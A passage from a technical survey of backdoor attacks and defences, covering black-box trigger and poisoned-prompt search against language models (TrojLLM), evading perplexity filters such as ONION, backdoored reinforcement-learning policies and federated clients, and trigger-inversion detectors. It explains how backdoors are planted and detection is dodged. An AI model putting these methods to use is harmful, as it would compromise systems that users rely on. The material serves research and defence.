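A policy gradient is the simplest way to train such a policy. The attacker computes the gradient on their own policy network, which requires no access to the victim model. *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-Trained Language Models* (Diao et al., 2023) applies a version of this method to ordinary prompts. Deng and colleagues use soft Q-learning, a related algorithm that did better than common policy-gradient methods in their early tests.

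Suppose the vocabulary has only three words: "lamp", "river" and "chair". The policy keeps a score s for each word and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(word) = exp(s of that word) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all words

The algorithm draws a word at random from these probabilities, observes the reward R, and compares it with a baseline b, such as the average of recent rewards. With a learning rate α, it then updates every score:

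chosen word: s ← s + α · (R − b) · (1 − π(word))

any other word: s ← s − α · (R − b) · π(word)

A reward above the baseline raises the chosen word's score and lowers the others, while a reward below it does the opposite. Without a baseline, any positive reward would make the chosen word more likely, even if it was worse than average.

In this example all scores start at zero, b is 0.5 and α is 1. The rewards are invented.

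| Step | lamp | river | chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Draw "river", reward 0.9 | 28.6% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| Draw "chair", reward 0.2 | 30.3% | 47.2% | 22.5% |

The second update makes "river" more likely, even though the algorithm didn't draw it, because "chair" earned a low reward. The algorithm hasn't tried "lamp" yet and will still draw it about three times in ten. As the updates continue, the policy concentrates on words that earn high rewards.

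When a trigger has several words, the algorithm applies the same update to each word choice, based on the finished trigger's single reward. If "river lamp" scores well only because of "river", "lamp" still becomes more likely. The algorithm needs more trials with one word but not the other to correct this.

### Why the combined search failed

The attacker needs a prompt that keeps the classifier accurate and a trigger that overrides it. The direct approach is to search for both at once and reward the sum of clean performance and attack performance. Xue and colleagues write that this often gives high attack success but low accuracy, such as nearly 100% attack success and about 50% accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

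The paper's results table shows a different pattern. It gives benign accuracy and attack success, in per cent, for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. MR contains film reviews, CR contains product reviews, Subj separates subjective from objective sentences, and AG's News has four topics.

| Dataset | Prompt and trigger together | Prompt only, with a fixed rare word as trigger | Clean prompt first, then trigger | Clean prompt, trigger, then extra prompt tokens |
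|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.1, 52.9 | 47.3, 98.1 | 91.9, 93.7 | 93.7, 96.7 |
| MR | 69.0, 54.8 | 57.7, 93.8 | 89.2, 86.7 | 88.3, 95.2 |
| CR | 73.1, 60.3 | 54.0, 94.5 | 88.7, 90.1 | 88.4, 95.9 |
| Subj | 61.4, 60.7 | 51.6, 97.4 | 83.1, 94.3 | 83.4, 98.0 |
| AG's News | 58.3, 27.4 | 26.1, 93.9 | 80.4, 94.2 | 82.9, 98.6 |

The joint search did poorly on both measures. If inputs from the target class count as successes, a trigger with no effect would have an attack success rate of about 50% on the two-class tasks and 25% on AG's News, close to what the joint search achieved. The paper doesn't specify whether it counts them.

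The prompt-only search achieved high attack success but low accuracy. Its accuracy is near 50% on the two-class tasks and 25% on AG's News, the same as a classifier that gives every input the same label. The search had apparently found prompts that make the model choose the target label whether or not the trigger is present. Deng and colleagues had warned that a badly designed reward can accidentally lead a prompt search to this result.

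A small calculation with invented figures shows why a combined reward can get stuck there. It simplifies the real reward to the sum of the two percentages for a two-class task.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Attack success | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prompt, useless trigger | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Prompt that always produces the target label | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Accurate prompt, effective trigger | 90 | 95 | 185 |

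The third candidate has the highest sum, so the attacker is maximizing the right objective. But the second candidate is much easier to find, and small changes to it tend to lose as much attack success as they gain in accuracy. This differs from the weighted-sum problem that motivated LADDER, where no choice of weight would select the best compromise.

### Accuracy first, trigger second

Xue and colleagues split the search into stages. The first looks for a prompt that gives high accuracy, without considering the attack. The second keeps that prompt fixed and looks for a trigger that gives high attack success. Ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger, so the second stage can't reduce accuracy on them, and the attacker doesn't have to weight accuracy against attack success.

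A third stage keeps the original prompt and adds a few tokens to it. The reward is again a combined one, the sum of the gap on clean inputs and the gap on triggered ones. A large gain on one can still offset a loss on the other, but the search now starts from a prompt and a trigger that already work. Xue and colleagues report that both accuracy and attack success fell substantially when they instead searched for a new poisoned prompt from scratch at this stage.

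The staged method clearly did better than either single search, and the same was true on GPT-2-large, the second model in this comparison. Part of the improvement may come from running two or three searches instead of one.

A drawback of searching in stages is that the first stage may choose a prompt that is hard to attack. Suppose prompt A has 92% accuracy and its best trigger succeeds 70% of the time, while prompt B has 91% accuracy and a trigger that succeeds 98% of the time. Most attackers would prefer B, but the first stage picks A for its higher accuracy, and the second stage can't change that choice.

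The AG's News results suggest that this matters. With the accuracy-first prompt, a one-token trigger succeeded only 40.79% of the time. The table shows how attack success (%) rose with longer triggers and with extra prompt tokens.

| Trigger length | No extra prompt tokens | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 40.79 | 46.92 | 61.29 |
| 2 tokens | 70.33 | 76.80 | 94.43 |
| 3 tokens | 94.17 | 96.18 | 98.58 |
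| 4 tokens | 97.31 | 98.01 | 98.83 |

Accuracy stayed between 80% and 83% throughout. The attacker protects accuracy by using a longer trigger, which a reader is more likely to notice. With two extra prompt tokens, a two-token trigger does about as well as a three-token trigger does without them.

### Eight models and a few baselines

On SST-2, Xue and colleagues tested one-token triggers on eight models, including Llama-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Attack success ranged from 88.2% for Llama-2 to 99.9% for GPT-3, and was 96.8% for GPT-4. Benign accuracy ranged from 80.9% to 93.7%. For four of the models, they report the accuracy of clean prompts of the same length, which averaged less than one percentage point above the benign accuracy. GPT-4 isn't among the four, so its loss of accuracy is unknown.

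Prompts and triggers also worked on models other than the one used in the search. Those found on RoBERTa-base did slightly better on the larger RoBERTa-large (98.71%, compared with 98.34% on RoBERTa-base), while those found on the large model fell from 96.65% to 91.9% on a smaller one. An attacker could therefore run the search on a smaller surrogate model.

TrojLLM comes close to the attack success of two gradient-based methods without using gradients, though the comparison is loose because the attacks needed different access to the model and different amounts of data. PPT, which tunes a prompt made of continuous numbers, reached 100% with a one-token trigger, compared with TrojLLM's 96.65% on the same model, but PPT used 60,613 examples and TrojLLM used 32. BadPrompt also used 32 examples and reached 97.1%, but its trigger had at least three tokens.

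It's less clear that the attack needs reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues scored about 96,000 candidates in a search for a two-token prompt, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If the trigger search was of similar size, the attacker could have tried every one-token trigger with fewer queries. TrojLLM doesn't report results for that exhaustive search or for a randomly chosen word. At 32 queries per candidate, a search of 96,000 candidates takes about three million queries, which the provider of a paid service might notice.

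### How much the poisoned prompt adds

A high attack success rate on a text model can mean that the model was easy to mislead even before it was backdoored. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose subtracting the clean model's success rate from the backdoored model's. They found that the backdoor was not the main reason several attacks with stylistic or syntactic triggers succeeded so often.

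The same subtraction works for TrojLLM, using clean and poisoned prompts instead of clean and poisoned models. Across the two models and five datasets, the triggers succeeded 93.4% of the time on average with a clean prompt and 97.5% with a poisoned one, so poisoning the prompt added about four percentage points. Most of the effect comes from inputs that mislead an unaltered model, and a user who replaced the poisoned prompt with the clean one would still be vulnerable.

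The prompt matters much more in a further experiment on rewriting text between Shakespeare's style and modern English, where the attack is much closer to a backdoor in the ordinary sense. The trigger lowered the output's style score only from 67.2 to 66.8 with a clean prompt, but from 65.5 to 32.5 with the poisoned prompt.

Several of the SST-2 triggers are words of praise or approval, so they also affect the meaning of the input. The paper doesn't specify the target label, but if it was "positive", adding such a word to a hostile review makes the review slightly more positive. A person might also be less certain of the correct label.

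### Fluency as stealth

Pixel distances have no direct equivalent in text. Replacing one word is a small edit by count, but it can produce nonsense or reverse the meaning. A stealthy text trigger has to read fluently and suit its surroundings. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, for instance, requires triggers to be natural sentences that fit their context.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which *ConfGuard* (2025) defines for a text of m tokens as

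perplexity = P(text)^(−1/m)

Here P(text) is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole text. A sentence of 20 words, each with a probability of 0.1 given the words before it, has a perplexity of 10. If an attacker inserts a word with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to about 15.5. In a sentence of five words with a probability of 0.1 each, the same insertion raises perplexity from 10 to about 46, so an unlikely word stands out more in a short text.

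A defence called ONION uses this effect. *RAP* (2021) describes it as removing words whose deletion makes perplexity drop sharply. How well it works depends on the trigger. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports tests on AG's News in which an attack called CBA succeeded on 26% to 50% of inputs after ONION had cleaned them, while another, Sleeper, still succeeded on all of them.

Fluent triggers are harder to filter. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested ONION on triggers written as natural phrases in instructions for robots. At the default setting, ONION removed at least one trigger word from 4 of 148 triggered instructions. A stricter setting caught 56.8% but also altered 94.6% of the clean instructions.

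Perplexity can miss other problems, such as a fluent phrase that doesn't belong in the text or changes its meaning. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) therefore also measures how closely the altered text matches the original in meaning, and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) counts grammatical errors. In the second study, attacks that insert words scored worse than unaltered text on perplexity and grammar, while attacks that paraphrase the whole text produced more natural results.

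Xue and colleagues base the reward only on the victim model's predictions, so it does not account for how detectable the triggers are. Their style-transfer experiment scores the fluency of the model's output, but not of the triggers. They report no perplexity for the triggers, no test with readers and no detection rate for ONION or any other defence. They suggest that users could detect a poisoned prompt by deleting tokens, which should reduce a clean prompt's accuracy more than a poisoned one's, but they report no results for this check.

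TrojLLM examines only one aspect of stealth, trigger length. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) measures length relative to the text, dividing the number of inserted trigger tokens by the text's length. By that measure, TrojLLM's triggers come to roughly 5% of an average SST-2 sentence and 8% of an average AG's News item. These triggers are short, but even one unrelated word can make a sentence look wrong. TrojLLM shows that an attacker can search for text triggers without gradients, but it doesn't show any gain in stealth.

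### The price of fluency

Making the search favor fluent triggers might have weakened the attack. Deng and colleagues found that their best ordinary prompts were often gibberish. When they allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the average perplexity of the prompts fell from about 254,000 to 82. Performance also dropped, with the score for preserving content falling from 72.1 to 52.4 on a task that involved rewriting reviews. They tested prompts, not triggers, so the effect on TrojLLM could be larger or smaller.

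Making triggers fluent seems to reduce attack success less when the attacker can alter the model. *BadMoE* (2025), which plants a backdoor in the model's weights, chose triggers with and without a limit on perplexity. The limit made the triggers much more fluent and had little effect on attack success. A likely reason is that an attacker who controls training can train the model to respond to an ordinary phrase, whereas TrojLLM has to find words that already influence a fixed model.

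Later searches have included language quality in the score. *Trigger Where It Hurts* (2025) ranks candidate triggers by a reward that balances attack success on a surrogate model against linguistic stealth. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) applied evolutionary search to text-to-image models, and *ElasticBack* (2026) applied it to language-model agents. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) used reinforcement learning as a baseline for selecting poisoned training data for language models.

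## Reinforcement learning that decides when and where to act

TrojLLM and the image searches determine what a trigger looks like. A robot or a game-playing program acts repeatedly, so an attacker also has to decide when to interfere. Interfering rarely, or keeping each disturbance within the normal range, can make the attack harder to detect, as a faint pattern does in an image. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because a policy chooses an action in every situation, and one of the possible actions is to do nothing.

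*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, treats a backdoor as stealthy if the poisoned policy performs about as well as a clean policy trained with the same algorithm. This criterion is the counterpart of unchanged benign accuracy and doesn't measure how often the trigger appears or how odd it looks.

### A policy and a trigger designed together

Researchers usually describe repeated decisions as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

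- a set of states, such as the positions a robot can occupy
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state
- a probability for each possible starting state

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

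V(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives after ten steps counts as 18.1.

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a policy that performs well in tests. After someone adopts the policy, the attacker disturbs the system it controls, for example by slightly desynchronising a motor. This trigger alters the system's transition probabilities rather than an image or sentence that the model reads.

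A second policy, the trigger policy, chooses a disturbance at each step. It bases the choice on the attacker's last few observations, because the attacker sees the system only intermittently and one observation may be missing. Wei and colleagues optimise the two policies together:

maximise V_attack(π, κ)

subject to V_normal(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · V_best

Here π is the published policy and κ is the trigger policy. V_attack is the attacker's expected reward while the trigger is active. V_normal is the value of π in the undisturbed system, V_best is the highest value any policy can reach there, and ε is the share of performance that the attacker may give up. A separate limit, d, caps how much a disturbance may change any transition probability.

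Joint design helps, for example, when a robot can reach its goal by a path beside a trap or by a slightly longer detour. The robot rarely slips under normal conditions, so the two routes have similar values and the path beside the trap passes the test. If the attacker can later make the robot slip more often, that path becomes far more dangerous. An attacker who designed the policy first and the trigger afterwards might have published the detour, leaving the trigger little to exploit.

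### Switching between attack and repair

Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker has a black-box simulator of the system. The attacker runs a policy in it and receives sampled trajectories of states, actions and rewards, along with the partial observations the attacker would have during a real attack, but can't see the transition probabilities. "Black-box" here refers to the environment, since the attacker writes the published policy and knows all its parameters.

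However, the attacker needs more than recordings of normal operation. They must run the simulator with the disturbances switched on to estimate the attack's reward. The constraint also requires an estimate of V_best, which the attacker could get by first training an ordinary policy.

The algorithm begins each iteration by estimating the published policy's value without the trigger. If the policy meets the constraint, a policy-gradient step changes both policies to increase the attacker's reward. If it breaks the constraint, the algorithm leaves the trigger unchanged and updates the published policy to improve its normal performance. The table shows four iterations with invented numbers. The best value is 15 and ε is 0.2, so the minimum allowed value is 12.

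| Iteration | Value without trigger | Limit of 12 | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | met | both policies, towards the attacker's reward |
| 2 | 12.3 | met | both policies, towards the attacker's reward |
| 3 | 11.6 | broken | published policy only, towards normal reward |
| 4 | 12.2 | met | both policies, towards the attacker's reward |

The value stays near the limit because the attack steps use up the slack that the repair steps create. *CRPO* (2020) introduced a switching rule of the same general form for safe reinforcement learning, where the constraint might cap the number of collisions.

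The only test environment was a 6-by-6 grid, where a robot could reach a target worth 20, a target worth 2 or traps worth −10. With ε at 0.2, the published policy had a value of 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it.

Much of that damage may not require a backdoor. With ε at zero, the published policy had to be as good as the best possible one, so it could be an ordinary clean policy, yet the trigger still reduced its value to 7.67. The best value lies between 13.49 and about 16.9, because 13.49 has to be at least 80% of it, so the disturbances removed roughly half. Wei and colleagues don't report how much value a normally trained policy loses under the same disturbances, which would separate the backdoor's effect from theirs.

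An ε of 0.2 is also a loose limit. The image attacks typically reduce accuracy by no more than a few points, and a user who had trained even a decent policy of their own might notice that the published one was a fifth worse.

The disturbances also exceeded the limit that Wei and colleagues report, d = 0.2. Normally the robot entered the intended cell with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. The attacker could switch to a precise setting, in which the robot never slipped, or an erratic one, in which it entered the intended cell with probability 0.4. The erratic setting therefore lowered the probability of entering the intended cell by 0.4.

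The formula for this trigger includes only the two altered settings, so the trigger apparently interfered at every step. The robot's movements could still look normal on average. If the trigger used the precise setting two thirds of the time and the erratic one for the rest, the robot would reach the intended cell 80% of the time, as usual, but would slip mainly where slipping did the most harm. An operator would have to compare slips by location to notice the difference. Wei and colleagues argue that small disturbances would pass a statistical test when data are limited, but they didn't run one.

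### A penalty for every trigger

Other attacks on reinforcement learning change what the victim observes. *TooBadRL* (2025), for instance, optimises when the trigger appears, which parts of the observation it alters and by how much. A trigger can also be a series of moves by another player. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defence, distinguishes single-step triggers from action-sequence triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an opponent's action sequence as stealthy because a defender has to recognise a subtle pattern over several steps.

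In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) study such triggers in two-player video games. The attacker supplies a ready-made opponent for the victim to train against. This opponent makes only legal moves and has no access to the victim's weights, rewards or observations. As a trigger, it occasionally stands still for a few steps. If the victim then happens to respond as the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the victim collects extra points and gradually learns to repeat that response after the trigger.

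Once training ends, any opponent who knows the trigger can exploit it. Liu and colleagues train a small trigger network to choose the moments. At each step it earns

game reward − p · (1 if it uses the trigger, 0 if it doesn't)

where p is the penalty per use. Suppose a game offers three moments for a trigger, with expected gains of 8, 3 and 1 that don't affect one another.

| Moment | Expected gain | Net gain, penalty 2 | Net gain, penalty 4 |
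|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The best strategy triggers at every moment with a positive net gain. A penalty of 2 leaves two triggers, A and B, with a total net gain of 7. A penalty of 4 leaves only A, as does any other penalty between 3 and 8, so the number of triggers falls in steps as the penalty rises. In a real game, the gains depend on one another, since a trigger at A might win the point and remove the opportunity at B.

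Using fewer triggers should lower the risk of detection. If an observer has an independent 5% chance of noticing each trigger, the chance of noticing at least one is 5% for a single trigger, 10% for two and 40% for ten. But an opponent that stands still may look much more suspicious in a game where players never pause than in one where they often do. A fixed penalty does not account for this, and Liu and colleagues did not test a detector that looks for unusual pauses.

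### How performance falls as triggers become more frequent

Liu and colleagues measured the victim's average score while the opponent spent between 0% and 30% of its time steps on the trigger. The table shows victims trained with one of the study's two learning algorithms. The networks marked "memory" retain information about earlier play, while the others receive only the ten most recent frames. Trigger success is the share of randomly timed triggers that produced the intended response.

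| Game and network | Trigger success | Score at 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 15.3 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Pong, memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 87.6 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 75.1 | 67.9 | 30.7 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 8.9 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Surround, memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

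More triggers meant a lower score in all twelve combinations of game, network and algorithm. The victim lost between 12% and 50% of its score when triggers took up 10% of the steps, and between 28% and 92% when they took up 30%. The paper's abstract cites an 80% reduction alongside "only 3% data corruption", but the 3% is the rate of triggers during training. Losses exceeded 80% in only three of the twelve combinations, all with triggers in 30% of the steps.

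The backdoor itself seems to cause the losses. When the opponent used the trigger against a clean Pong player, that player's score rose slightly, from 18.9 to 19.4. TrojLLM's triggers, by contrast, worked nearly as well on a clean prompt.

Liu and colleagues report no scores for an opponent that uses the same number of triggers at random times, so their measurements don't show how much of the damage comes from the trigger network's learned timing.

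The attack is also easier to notice in training than Liu and colleagues suggest. In Pong, a victim trained against an opponent with a 1% trigger rate scored 18.8 without triggers, nearly the same as a clean player's 18.9. At 3%, the attack's default, the score fell to 15.3, and at 5% to 12.2. Their detailed comparison of training statistics covers only the 1% rate, at which the average game of Surround grew from 1,241 to 1,837 steps. They see no noticeable differences, but a user who knew how long games usually last could have noticed that one.

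They also trained a network to choose when triggers appeared during training, rewarding it for each success. The success rate in training generally exceeded 80%, but in later tests in Pong the trigger worked only 12% to 26% of the time, compared with 31% to 48% after randomly timed training. The network had learned to pick moments when the attacker's desired response did the victim no harm, so the victim never had to learn to respond to the trigger when doing so was harmful, which is when an attacker needs it to work.

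### POLAR: choosing which layers to alter

In federated learning, where a server combines model updates from many clients, a malicious client can make its update harder to detect by altering only some of the neural network's layers. A few layers may be enough to carry a backdoor, and *POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose them. Its trigger is a small square of fixed pixels in the corner of the image, much like the BadNets patch, rather than a pattern found by search.

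In each round, the malicious client trains one clean and one poisoned copy of the shared model. A policy gives each layer a probability of being selected. A network of 20 layers has about a million possible selections, and testing them all would take far too long, so the client samples some at random using these probabilities. For each sample, it copies the selected layers from the poisoned model into the clean one and measures how often the backdoor works. A policy gradient then raises the probability of layers that appeared in successful selections.

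Yu and colleagues describe POLAR's reward as feedback from the server, but in the printed algorithm it depends only on how well the backdoor works in models that the client assembles and tests itself. Whether the server accepted the previous update has no effect on the reward. The only part of POLAR that promotes stealth is therefore a penalty meant to keep the number of altered layers small.

That penalty adds up the logarithms of the layers' probabilities instead of simply counting layers, which puts more pressure on layers the policy already tends to reject. The pressure on a layer with a 10% probability is nine times that on a layer with a 90% probability. Lowering any probability always reduces the penalty, so only the reward can prevent the policy from choosing no layers, although Yu and colleagues write that the penalty does this too.

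POLAR did well against six defences that screen or adjust client updates, with a higher average attack success rate than an earlier rule-based method in 15 of 18 combinations of defence and model. In one combination, it succeeded only about 12% of the time. On one network, testing every pair of layers did about as well as POLAR but took more than twice as long.

Yu and colleagues measure stealth by how often the server accepts the malicious client's update. Under two of the defences, that rate ranged from 34% to 100% and was usually much higher than for honest clients. With one defence that accepts four of ten updates per round, the server accepted POLAR's updates for one model 97% of the time, compared with 42% for honest clients. The defence failed, but an operator who kept a tally for each client might notice that a few were accepted almost every time.

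Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) had already used reinforcement learning for federated backdoors in a workshop paper, *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*. Their attacker also fixes the trigger in advance. The policy adjusts how malicious clients train and scale their updates. It learns before the real training starts, in a simulator built from the attacker's own data. The attacker must know which defence the server uses, but the policy can plan over many rounds. Two hundred rounds after the attack stopped, the backdoor still worked 80% of the time, while the success rates of rival attacks had fallen below 40%.

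### Penalties and constraints

The trigger network and POLAR use penalties, while Wei and colleagues use a constraint. A penalty discourages triggers but doesn't guarantee any particular rate of them, so an attacker who needs to stay below some rate can't tell from the penalty alone whether the attack will do so. In the example with gains of 8, 3 and 1, a penalty of 4 left one trigger, but in a game with four independent gains of 8, 7, 6 and 5, it would leave all four. If each point in the original example counted as ten, the same penalty would leave all three triggers.

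Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the same objection to fixed penalties across deep learning. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, though they concede that a finer search might succeed. They also point out that some solutions can't be reached with any weight, as with trigger Q in the earlier weighted-sum example.

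POLAR shows how badly a penalty can miss. The table gives its results against one defence on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty weight | Average attack success | Server accepts the update | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 88% | 8 |
| 5 | 86% | 89% | 8 |
| 10 | 91% | 93% | 5 |
| 20 | 38% | 97% | 5 |

Doubling the penalty weight from 10 to 20 cut the attack's success by more than half and raised the share of updates the server accepted by four percentage points. The number of layers stayed at five, so the stronger penalty presumably led the policy to choose layers that were less effective for the attack. The server already accepted 88% of the updates with no penalty, so the penalty accounts for only a modest gain in stealth.

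A constraint sets the level directly. With a limit of two triggers, the search selects A and B however the game counts points. But the constraint also allows a second trigger that gains almost nothing, because triggers within the limit carry no penalty. As with the limits on image triggers, a loose constraint lets the search use everything it is allowed, and a tight one may rule out every useful attack.

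The guarantee may also cover less than it seems to. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) defines a constrained Markov decision process as one that limits the expected total cost of a policy. A limit of two expected triggers per game would therefore allow none in nine games out of ten and twenty in the tenth, where a watcher would probably notice them. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

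Constraints are also harder to optimise. A common method treats the constraint as a penalty whose weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy is below it. Belouadah and colleagues explain that this weight reacts late, so the policy can swing between breaking the limit and being too cautious. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), such methods guarantee the constraint only for the policy they converge to. That is enough for an attacker who searches in a simulator and publishes only the final policy. It would be riskier for a client in POLAR's position, because the client sends updates to the server during the search and could expose itself in any round that breaks the limit.

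## Defenders who search for the trigger

A defender who receives a finished model has an easier search than the attacker did, because testing a candidate trigger takes a few predictions instead of a training run.

In trigger inversion, the defender looks for one small change that makes the model give many different inputs the same output. If such a change exists, the model may have a backdoor, and the defender can use the recovered trigger to remove the backdoor through training.

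### From attack objective to detection test

Most trigger inversion uses gradients, since a defender who holds the model also holds its weights. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe the usual form. A candidate consists of a pattern P, which gives new pixel values, and a mask M, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is

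x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

For a possible target class t, the defender looks for

the P and M that minimise  loss(t) + α · Σ M

The loss is low when the model assigns the altered images to class t, and Σ M is the size of the trigger. These two terms match the attacker's two aims, success and a small change, and α plays the role of λ. But the defender doesn't know the target class, so the search has to run once for every class.

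Neural Cleanse then compares the sizes. Suppose the classes of a seven-class model need triggers of 9, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63 and 67 pixels. The median is 58, and the median distance from that value is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to estimate the normal spread, about 7.4 pixels. The first class lies 49 pixels below the median, or 6.6 times the spread, which is above the alarm level of 2.

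The test works only if the search can represent the real trigger. A mask and a pattern describe a patch well, but they are a poor way to describe a slight warp of the whole image. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that inversion methods that find one attack's triggers can miss another's, so a defender who doesn't know the type of attack may search for the wrong kind of trigger. This limitation may also be why LFBA and LADDER evaded Neural Cleanse.

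Computation time is another obstacle. To find a backdoor that affects only one source class, the defender has to search every pair of classes as well. A model with 23 classes then needs 23 + 23 × 22 = 529 searches, and Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning one such model in 15 hours. Shen and colleagues reduced the work with a bandit algorithm, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Here it chooses which class or pair to search next, and the search itself still uses gradients. Each class or pair first gets two short rounds of search. The algorithm then spends most of its remaining rounds where the trigger is small or shrinking quickly, with some random choices in case the true target started slowly.

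### Clean models that raise the alarm

A small patch can change how a model classifies an image even when the model has no backdoor. For example, pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats may be enough to make a clean model classify them as dogs. If the smallest trigger in the seven-class example needed 40 pixels instead of 9, it would still be 2.4 times the normal spread below the median, and Neural Cleanse would report a backdoor even if nobody had planted one.

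Such cases are common. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a clean model that classifies a hummingbird as a junco when a 25 by 25 pixel patch with a junco's eyes and beak appears in the corner. In one round of TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found at least one natural trigger in each of 56 normally trained models. Some were smaller than planted triggers, so a stricter size limit would not solve the problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still treats these false alarms as a primary concern.

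Shen and colleagues added a check for symmetry. If two classes look alike, a small change can usually turn either into the other, but a planted trigger tends to work in only one direction. The check relies on two classes looking alike, so it helps less when a natural trigger sends every class to the same target.

A false alarm of this kind may still reveal a real weakness. An attacker could use a natural trigger without planting a backdoor, much as TrojLLM's triggers worked on clean prompts. But the false alarm might also lead the owner to discard a sound model or accuse an honest supplier.

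### An evolutionary search inside one image

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, use a filter called CETF to inspect each image the model receives. If the image carries a patch trigger, the filter only has to find where the patch is, rather than search all possible patterns.

A Grad-CAM heatmap, which requires the model's gradients, first narrows the search to one area. An evolutionary search then looks there for a rectangle, described by its corner position, height and width. The method is differential evolution, which starts with 40 random rectangles. For each rectangle u, it picks two others, a and b, and computes

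v = u + 0.3 · (a − b)

If the left edges of u, a and b are at columns 20, 26 and 16, the left edge of v is at column 23. A child takes each of its four numbers from u or v with equal probability and replaces u only if it scores higher. As the rectangles gather around the trigger, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps without a cooling schedule.

The score is

fitness = 1000 · flag + 1000 · flips − s² ÷ S

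Here flag is 1 if painting over the rectangle changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. To compute flips, the filter pastes the rectangle onto ten clean images and takes the share that the model then assigns to the suspect image's class. The rectangle has area s and the image has area S. The table applies the formula to a 32-by-32-pixel image of a traffic sign, with invented values for flag and flips.

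| Rectangle | Area | flag | flips | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 2 by 2 trigger | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| Trigger with its surroundings | 64 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,996 |
| Half the trigger | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Central symbol of a clean sign | 256 | 1 | 0.3 | 1,236 |

Covering the symbol on a genuine sign also changes the prediction, so the flag can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature. The pasting test distinguishes them because a trigger also changes the predictions for unrelated images. After the search, CETF rejects the input if pasting the best rectangle onto clean images changes more than half of them to the input's predicted class.

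The size penalty depends on the image's resolution, so this weighted sum has the same problem with units as the attackers' scores. A rectangle that covers a quarter of the image loses 64 points at 32 by 32 but 3,136 at 224 by 224. The other terms add up to at most 2,000, so the penalty effectively rules out such a large trigger in the bigger image but barely affects its score in the smaller one.

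### Detection, repair and computing cost

Zhou and colleagues tested models for traffic signs and faces. The table gives the share of attacks (%) that still succeeded after each defence. NEO looks for the trigger by trying blocks of the image at random.

| Model | No defence | CETF | CETF with repair | Neural Cleanse | NEO | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, ResNet20 | 99.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.93 | 55.04 |
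| Faces, VGG16 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7.63 | 13.96 | 0.19 |
| Faces, MobileNet | 99.39 | 0.72 | 0 | 6.49 | 7.21 | 15.55 |

CETF alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.75 points, so it rarely rejected clean images. It also stopped every attack that used two or three patches at once, whereas 41% of the three-patch attacks got past Neural Cleanse.

The size of the search mattered. With ten rectangles instead of 40, 15.49% of the attacks on the sign model succeeded, more than with NEO. The comparison with NEO doesn't show how much evolution helps, because NEO also uses blocks of fixed size and a different decision rule. A random search with CETF's score and the same number of trials would be a fairer baseline.

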